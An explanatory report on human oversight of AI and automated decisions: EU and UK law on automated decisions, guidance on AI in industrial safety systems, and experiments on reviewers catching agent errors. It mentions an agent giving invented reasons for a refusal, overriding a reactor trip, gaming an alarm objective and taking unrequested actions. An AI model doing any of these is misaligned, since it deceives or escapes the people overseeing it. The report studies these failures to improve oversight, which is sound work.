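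The third reason is contestability, meaning that a person can challenge a decision and get it changed. They need to know the reasons for the decision, and someone with the power to reverse it must consider their challenge. The explanation and the review can both happen after the decision takes effect, so contestability alone does not justify a ban on automatic execution. But contestability depends on people appealing, and many won't, as Cigna expected of its patients. A successful appeal may also come too late, for instance if a landlord has already rented the apartment to someone else.

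### When a credit score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a debt. A lender refused credit to a person known in court papers as OQ after receiving unfavorable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. When the state of Hesse's data protection authority took no further action, OQ went to court.

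SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The German court referred the question to the CJEU, which ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks the CJEU's reasoning into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was significant enough, but there was a dispute about whether a score is a decision. On that question, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

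The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, only the lender would have to explain it, but lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA knows, but would have had no duty to explain. By treating the score as a decision, the CJEU put that duty on SCHUFA, which then also needed one of the three exceptions. The CJEU seriously doubted that the German law on scoring provided a valid one, but left that question to the German court.

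A credit score is only a recommendation on the four-level scale, but after this ruling, software limited to "recommend" can still violate Article 22 if the people who receive its advice almost always follow it. A company that sells risk ratings produced by an AI agent could be in SCHUFA's position, even though it never deals with the applicant. The CJEU did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A lender that follows it 99 percent of the time is probably covered, but it is unclear whether one that follows it 70 percent of the time would be.

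### What the applicant must be told

The CJEU's next major ruling on scoring began with a refused cell phone contract in Austria. According to heise online's *ECJ* (2025), an operator denied a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the company had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The court responsible for enforcing that judgment then asked the CJEU what the company had to provide.

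In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a woman's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that general principles are insufficient. The explanation must concern the individual case and can include how the result would have changed if the data had been different.

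Dun & Bradstreet may also have to explain why the result it reported to the customer differs from the one it used, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for AI agents built on language models. If someone asks such an agent why it refused a loan, it can write a plausible reason that had no influence on the refusal. To find the real reason, a bank could change one fact in the application and run the agent again, several times if its answers vary. Alternatively, the agent could collect the data and leave the score to a conventional program, whose calculation the bank can reproduce exactly.

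### An agent refuses a loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for an €8,000 loan. The bank's AI agent reads her account statements and mistakes a single €600 transfer to her brother for a monthly debt payment. It concludes that she cannot afford the loan and drafts a refusal.

At first, an employee must click "confirm" before the refusal goes out. He confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, and sees only the agent's summary. The summary lists debt payments of €600 a month, so he confirms. Although the agent formally acts with approval, the refusal is still solely automated under the regulators' guidelines because the employee has no real influence on it. The bank has violated Article 22 unless an exception applies.

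If the bank relies on the contract exception, it must let her contest the refusal. Her chances of overturning it then depend on how the bank explains it. A list of the model's variables would not help her, but if the bank tells her that it counted €600 a month in debt payments and would otherwise have approved the loan, she can point out the mistake.

Now suppose the employee has 20 minutes per file and can read the statements, call the applicant and grant the loan against the agent's advice. He notices that the transfer happened only once and approves the loan. Article 22 does not restrict this decision, because a human made it. Reviewing files this way is expensive, since the same 400 refusals would take about 17 employees a full day.

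Even real review leaves some legal uncertainty. A careful reviewer will rarely overrule an agent that is usually right, and after SCHUFA, a court might take the high agreement rate as a sign that the bank draws strongly on the agent. The bank would need other evidence of real review, such as the time its reviewers spend, the documents they open and the outcomes they changed.

Under a 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can request human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also takes part. She can ask for an explanation, give her view and have the lender review its decision. A bank therefore gains less from claiming that a token click was a human decision.

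### Britain allows most automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made this change, organizations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most decisions, but they must provide safeguards.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
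|---|---|---|
| Decisions that use ordinary personal data | Forbidden unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows them | Generally allowed with safeguards |
| Decisions that use sensitive data | Require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Require explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
| Human involvement that takes a decision outside the rules | Not defined in the article | "Meaningful" involvement |
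| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |

British law writes into statute the regulators' test for whether human review is merely token. An organization judging whether a person's involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. Ministers can issue regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a government could loosen or tighten the test without a new act of Parliament.

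In Britain, the bank could let its agent refuse the €8,000 loan on its own, without the applicant's consent, as long as the bank told her about the decision and gave her a way to challenge it. But account statements contain a lot of sensitive information. A payment to a clinic may reveal an illness, and a monthly fee may reveal union membership. If the agent bases its refusal even partly on such data, the stricter rule applies. To use the looser rule, the bank would have to keep these details from the agent or be able to show that the agent did not use them.

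The British approach suits people who would rather have a quick answer and appeal if it is wrong. It also shifts work from the company to the customer. An applicant who does not know that the agent misread her statement, or who is too discouraged to complain, gets no human decision.

### The EU's unfinished revision of Article 22

The EU has considered loosening its rule. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when organizations may make them. The three exceptions would have remained, but a company could have called automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The bank with 50 applicants a day would then have had a much stronger case.

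The Commission presented this as a clarification. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that it moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording could matter in court, because judges usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a list of permitted uses more broadly.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, were also reluctant to restructure Article 22. Their first compromise text appeared to leave the restructuring out, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the omission. A later draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), amended the article but again described a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It also kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome.

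The member states agreed on their negotiating position for the whole package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after Parliament has settled its position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this will probably happen in February 2027. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) notes that a draft by two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed earlier. Meanwhile, the original Article 22 still applies.

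### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to human control. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The developer must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
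- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output; and
- stop the system safely.

The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

Nothing in this list generally requires a person to approve each decision. A human on the loop can be enough, so Article 14 usually permits automatic execution. However, it forbids automatic execution for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

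The AI Act applies in addition to the GDPR. A bank could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act by giving trained employees a live view of its loan agent and a working stop button, yet still violate Article 22 of the GDPR if the agent refused applications that no one had considered individually. If an employee personally decides every application, the bank satisfies Article 22, but the AI Act still requires the developer to design the software so that the employee can recognize its errors.

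Article 14 does not yet bind anyone in practice. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and lifts. Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the change on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

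## Keeping language models out of safety functions in industrial plants

Power plants, waterworks and factories depend on machines that act without anyone's approval, because some dangers develop faster than people can react. Regulators allow and often require this automatic execution if engineers can predict the machine's behavior and verify it. Large language models don't meet that condition. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries advised plant operators against letting these models make safety decisions.

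### Control systems and safety systems

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves, turbines and circuit breakers. A software error in OT can release toxic gas or cut off a city's water.

Engineers often describe a plant's computers in layers. Sensors and valves are at the bottom, followed by local controllers that each run a piece of equipment, then systems that let operators supervise a process or the whole site. The company's business network is at the top. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and other partners wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance notes that language models typically work in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Predictive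 models already work lower down, for instance to spot early signs of a failing machine.

Plants also separate ordinary control from safety functions. Suppose a chemical reactor should run at 150°C, and a controller keeps it there by adjusting the flow of cooling water. If the controller fails and the temperature reaches 180°C, a safety system "trips" the reactor by cutting off the feed and starting emergency cooling. The safety system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the controller does not also disable the trip.

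### Why some actions must be automatic

When a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay detects the surge in current and opens a circuit breaker, often within a tenth of a second. An operator would need longer than that to notice an alarm, and the current could meanwhile destroy a transformer or start a fire. In nuclear plants, protection systems shut down the reactor when measurements such as pressure or temperature cross a set limit. Requiring a person to approve each of these actions would make the equipment more dangerous.

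The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers 2023 to 2027, distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system follows rules that people wrote in advance, while an autonomous system's training on data determines both when it acts and what it does.

Engineers can test a fixed rule directly. They can feed the chemical reactor's safety system a reading of 179°C, then one of 181°C, and check that it trips only the second time. They can also estimate how often it will fail. Suppose the reactor has three temperature sensors and trips if at least two of them read 180°C or more. If each sensor independently misses 1 in 100 cases of overheating, the probability that at least two miss the same case is

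*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003*

or about 1 in 3,400. The true figure would be higher if something could disable several sensors at once, such as a manufacturing defect, so engineers look for shared causes separately.

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) acknowledged in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method yet exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They also pointed out that reactor operators can memorize the logic of a conventional circuit and readily see when it malfunctions, whereas the way many AI systems turn inputs into outputs is largely opaque.

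### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. A language model can also hallucinate, or invent a plausible but false answer. This is dangerous even if the model only gives advice, since an operator told that an open valve is closed may do the wrong thing.

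The agencies describe several other problems that make AI hard to trust with safety:

- Developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same sensor readings can produce different answers.
- A model can become less accurate when the plant changes, for example after a switch to a new raw material.
- People may be unable to trace how the model reached a decision, which makes errors harder to correct and audits harder to pass.
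- The model may respond too slowly for the process it controls.
- False alarms can distract operators or cause unnecessary shutdowns.

The advice does not exclude all machine learning from the lower layers. The agencies note that some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help keep equipment in a known safe state. Engineers can test a model that sorts vibration readings into "normal" and "abnormal" far more thoroughly than one that accepts any text. But the agencies do not specify how reliable a small model must be before a safety function may depend on it.

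For ordinary control, the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but they do not forbid it. They urge caution because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. If AI changes the control logic, they recommend adding points at which a person must intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or two sensors disagree.

The agencies also want plants to decide in advance when to stop using the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. At the chemical plant, the ordinary controller might take over if the AI's temperature predictions were wrong by more than 3°C for ten minutes. Manual control may not last long as a fallback. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations beyond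 48 hours. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which could reduce that figure further.

The agencies also recommend designing the network to limit what the AI can do. They prefer that the plant send data out to the AI rather than give the AI a permanent connection into the plant. With a strictly one-way link, an agent can analyze the readings and advise an operator, but it cannot move a valve, even if an attacker takes over the agent.

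All of this guidance is voluntary and creates no new duties, but a plant that ignores it may still violate existing safety rules.

### Advice on agents in 2026

CISA, ASD and their partners followed in May 2026 with general guidance on agents, ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They observe that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defense. That use is hard to reconcile with the accompanying announcement, in which ASD (2026) told organizations to introduce agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD’s ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, organizations should expand an agent's autonomy only as their security controls mature, and keep meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions. In July, ASD (2026) recommended human approval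 for high-impact or sensitive actions.

In August, ASD (2026) warned of "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves its objective but defeats the user's intention. An agent told to reduce the number of alarms at a plant could raise the temperature at which they sound. US agencies then published ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents, from preparation through detection and recovery to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

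### The nuclear regulator's levels of autonomy

The NRC's strategic plan describes five levels of AI use in nuclear plants. The agency calls them "notional" and has not set requirements for each one, noting only that higher levels may need greater scrutiny. The last column of the table lists what an applicant would probably have to show, inferred from the three regulators' 2024 paper, which is not formal guidance either.

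| Level | What the AI does | What an applicant would probably have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | Nothing | Nothing about AI |
| 1: Insight | Helps with work that would not affect safety or control | Errors have no indirect effect on safety |
| 2: Collaboration | Recommends actions that could affect safety or control, which a person checks and carries out | Staff can verify each recommendation before acting |
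| 3: Operation | Decides and acts under human supervision | The supervisor can intervene in time, or other systems contain the error |
| 4: Fully autonomous | Operates and adapts without human intervention or oversight | The AI is reliable enough alone, or independent systems keep the plant safe when it fails |

Indirect effects can make even the lower levels hard to assess. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that analyzes maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and finds work that the plant could skip. With less maintenance, the turbine might shut down unexpectedly more often. The reactor would then have to shut down too, putting extra demand on its safety systems.

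The scale also has no obvious place for "act with approval". At Level 2, a person carries out the AI's recommendation, while at Level 3, the AI acts under supervision. An agent that operates a control itself after a person clicks to approve falls between the two, so an applicant could argue for Level 2, which may bring lighter scrutiny.

Existing rules apply at every level. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* says that an AI system running on a digital platform must meet the requirements for digital instrumentation. In October 2024, after examining its regulations and more than 500 guides, the NRC found its framework generally sufficient for AI. But *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that 71 guides had potential gaps, some because they imply that a person will take certain actions. The working group preferred new guidance to new regulations and warned that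 without guidance, neither applicants nor evaluators can easily judge whether an application is complete.

### One plant, four actions

The same distinctions apply to the chemical reactor that runs at 150°C and trips at 180°C, although the NRC does not regulate chemical plants. Suppose the reactor's owner installs an agent built on a language model.

At first, the agent only reads a copy of the sensor data and reports possible faults, such as a cooling pump vibrating more than it did last month. A false report leads to an unnecessary inspection, and if the agent misses a real fault, operators still have their own gauges and alarms.

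Next, the agent proposes raising the setpoint, the controller's target temperature, to 154°C to increase output. An operator decides whether to make the change and, if so, enters it. To catch a hallucination, the operator needs the original laboratory results as well as the agent's summary of them.

The owner could then let the agent change the setpoint directly. A conventional controller might accept only values from 145°C to 158°C and limit how fast they change. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest such limits for nuclear plants, because if every permitted output is safe, safety need not depend on the AI. The engineers must also check combinations of permitted values, since 158°C may be safe with normal cooling but not with the lowest permitted flow. Even with these limits, the December guidance favors keeping a person in the loop. ExxonMobil's framework similarly calls for approval or another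 safeguard when an agent sends commands to a chemical process.

If one temperature sensor reads 182°C while the other two read 151°C, an agent might classify the first sensor as broken and try to override the safety system to avoid an expensive shutdown. It may be right, but an agent that can block a shutdown can disable the protection against its own mistakes. If false data had led it to overheat the reactor, the same data could lead it to block the shutdown. The override is also unnecessary when the safety system requires two high readings, because a single broken sensor can't trigger a shutdown. The agent should therefore have no connection that would let it change or bypass the safety system.

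### Could the rule exclude a safer system?

A fixed rule against AI in safety functions could eventually lead to deaths. If an AI system learned to recognize dangerous overheating ten minutes before the temperature reached 180°C, a plant that relied only on the 180°C threshold would be less safe. The three nuclear regulators accept that AI may reduce errors and that developers may in time find ways to verify it for high-consequence uses. They already see a case for AI where failure is tolerable, such as replacing workers who handle hazardous material in a glove box. Developers are also working on AI for reactor control, including in a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that Larson (2026) describes in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*.

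It is difficult to prove in advance that such a system is safer. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a safety function at the third of four integrity levels that acts only on demand must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. By the *3 / n* rule used for Utah's prescription pilot, showing this through testing alone would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. A plant that needed the safety function once a year would take about 3,000 years to collect them. Simulations are faster, but they cover only the accidents that engineers thought to include. Retraining the model can also make earlier results obsolete. Conventional systems would need just as many trials, but engineers can also inspect their logic and calculate their failure rates from those of their parts.

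A plant can test the AI without giving it control of the trip. The AI could first run alongside the safety system and record when it would have shut the reactor down. If its record was good, the owner could let it order shutdowns in addition to those the safety system triggers, but never prevent one. This arrangement would provide much of the benefit of earlier warnings while leaving the 180°C trip in place. It would still carry risk, because unnecessary shutdowns cost money and can strain other safety equipment.

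Regulators can also revise a rule as verification improves. In November 2026, the NRC proposed removing language that seemed to bar plants from digital upgrades to reactor protection systems, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The proposal covers digital equipment in general rather than AI. A rule that required proof of a safety function's failure rate, whatever the technology, would need less revision than one that named language models, because an AI system could qualify once its developer supplied that proof.

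## Whether human approval catches errors

Human approval stops some of an AI agent's mistakes, but experiments suggest it misses many. When researchers planted errors in agents' work, programmers fixed 39 percent of the hidden defects, and members of the public blocked about 60 percent of the actions they had not asked for. Doctors who receive wrong advice from a language model also do worse than doctors who receive correct advice, even after training. A cap of "act with approval" therefore protects people only as well as its reviewers catch errors, and a firm can measure how well they do so by planting errors of its own.

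### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that people make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. A clerk makes an error of commission by approving an agent's proposed payment of €12,000 for 100 pumps when the receipt on the desk shows 90. If a supplier overcharges the company for months and the clerk never checks because the agent didn't mention it, the clerk makes an error of omission. Approval rules do little about omissions because they apply only when an agent proposes something.

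Alert fatigue develops when people receive many warnings or requests, most of them harmless, and stop reading them carefully. It builds up over a day or a month, whereas automation bias can affect the first request. Sending fewer requests may therefore reduce fatigue without making reviewers more skeptical.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. One of the clearest measurements of it in medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

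### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In summer 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors would notice errors in advice from ChatGPT. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the advice. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received advice without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three of the six cases.

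The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose advice contained errors, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. However, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the first group rather than errors harming the second.

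In a Spanish experiment, 13 family doctors carried out 260 voice consultations with simulated patients (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so 39 percent of the time, because the cases were hard and people and software often made the same mistake. The difference of 17 points could be due to chance in a study this small. Overall, the assistant helped. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 75 percent of consultations with its suggestions and 62 percent without. One of the researchers works for the company that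 makes the assistant.

Experience seems to protect some reviewers from being misled by AI errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents early in their training chose the right next step in 77 percent of cases when the estimate was sound and 45 percent when it was wrong. Advanced residents barely changed, at 91 and 89 percent. This result is more encouraging than the mammogram experiment, where even very experienced radiologists did badly. But the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, which may have made them easy for a trained reader to spot.

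How an AI system presents its answer also matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with citations and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

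Chanda and colleagues then looked at the 48 decisions in which the doctor had been right and the AI wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the errors with convincing citations may have been more plausible to begin with. Even so, the result suggests a risk for approval screens, where the agent that proposes an action often also supplies the reasons for it.

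The total harm depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow it when it is. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 percent. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so pathologists were misled in one in ten of those cases. A low rate of harm may therefore be due more to an accurate model than to vigilant reviewers.

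Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who did not. They could not tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. The comparison does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

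### Do people and AI do better together?

An approval rule creates a team in which the AI proposes and a person decides. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on such teams, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The teams tended to beat the better of the two when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better.

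Those experiments mostly predate current language models, but later trials show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

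These results suggest that a reviewer who is worse at a task than the agent may reject good proposals about as readily as bad ones. However, an average score counts every mistake equally, while an approval rule exists mainly to stop the rare, very harmful ones. A reviewer who lowered the average by objecting to minor issues could still be worth having if she stopped one disastrous payment. The trials with planted errors come closer to testing this, though errors are far more common in them than they should be in real work.

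### Approving an agent's work

In an experiment by Yan, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of these seven actions. For another group, an AI model approved routine actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. This group had fewer distractions but blocked only 54 percent of the unrequested actions.

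Some approvals were reasonable. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few travelers would mind. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were traveling. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

Programmers did worse with errors they had to find themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

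Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A firm that wants good reviewers should therefore probably choose them for their expertise in the work under review rather than their experience with AI agents.

These experiments used invented tasks, and nobody lost money or data by approving a mistake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either purely theoretical or based on experiments like these. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts, but they might also become less careful after approving a thousand correct payments, which an hour-long experiment can't show.

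Even so, the share of errors that reviewers catch can decide whether review is worth its cost. In the formula *p × L > c*, the probability *p* that a review prevents a loss is

*p = e × d*

where *e* is the share of actions that are wrong and *d* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. Suppose 3 percent of invoices contain a €1,200 overcharge and each review costs €20. A perfect reviewer saves an average of €36 per invoice, so review pays for itself. A reviewer who catches 40 percent saves €14.40, and the company loses money on every review.

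### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic says that constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. It made this point when introducing a feature that replaces most of the requests.

Experienced users are also about twice as likely as beginners to let Claude Code run without any approvals. Anthropic cautions that this may partly reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences, since the software originally asked for approval by default. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code normally starts in "auto mode", in which software reviews actions in place of the user, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users who want to approve actions themselves now usually have to choose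 that setting.

Like a low override rate, a 93 percent approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. The table gives a hypothetical example in which a good reviewer and a poor one both approve 93 percent of requests. Each receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 52 of 980 | 68 of 980 |
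| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |
| Share of harmful requests caught | 90% | 10% |

The last row matters most, but a firm can't calculate it from ordinary records because nobody knows how many requests were harmful. The doctors' 91 percent agreement with the AI in Utah's prescription pilot is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a firm plants harmful requests, it knows the total and can count how many the reviewer stops. It also needs to count how many harmless requests the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejected everything would stop every harmful request.

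### Does oversight make bad systems look safe?

The public policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. Yet the promise of a human reviewer reassures critics, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it could not have justified on its own merits. When the algorithm does harm, the blame falls on the employee who approved its output instead of on the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

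Cigna's batch-signed insurance denials fit this account well, since a doctor's signature made an automatic process look like medical judgment. Imperfect oversight still helps if the agent would be in use either way, because blocking 60 percent of unwanted actions is much better than blocking none. Green's argument is strongest where people accept the system because they are promised human review. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that evidence.

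Some financial regulators also doubt that approval of individual decisions is the right safeguard. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that firms' overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). In June, the FSB's draft guidance favored "human-in-command" oversight for agents, in which people set an agent's boundaries but do not approve each decision (The Asian Banker, *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*). The FSB reasoned that people cannot check every step in real time, because an agent may take hundreds of steps toward a goal and make a mistake at any of them.

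Green and the regulators both want to hold the organization responsible rather than the person who clicks "approve". But Green would keep some algorithms out of use until there is evidence that oversight works, while the FSB draft assumes that agents will spread and explores other ways to supervise them. The draft still recommends approval by one or two people for agent payments above a set value.

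### Choosing what people review

One way to improve approval is to ask for it less often, at points where a person can make a difference. The Asian Banker describes a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Its agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The analysts can study each rule properly, which they couldn't do for every transaction. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20 percent in a year, partly because of the agent. However, one bad rule could affect thousands of customers.

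Fewer requests will not help if reviewers still don't know what to look for. In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve all 18 actions spent about eight seconds on each, and those who received ten requests spent about 12 seconds on each but did not block more. But eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue, so the benefit of fewer requests could be larger for someone who receives hundreds a day.

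*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should be more involved, supervising an agent while it runs, because they cannot reliably catch its errors by looking at its finished work. This could suit a long task such as writing software, where an early misunderstanding affects everything after it. It would be hard to apply to a bank's payments because it would require so many staff.

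Reviewers also need time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so this does not prove that a longer review would have found more. The successful programmers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A firm that judges its reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore penalize the best ones.

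### Giving reviewers independent evidence

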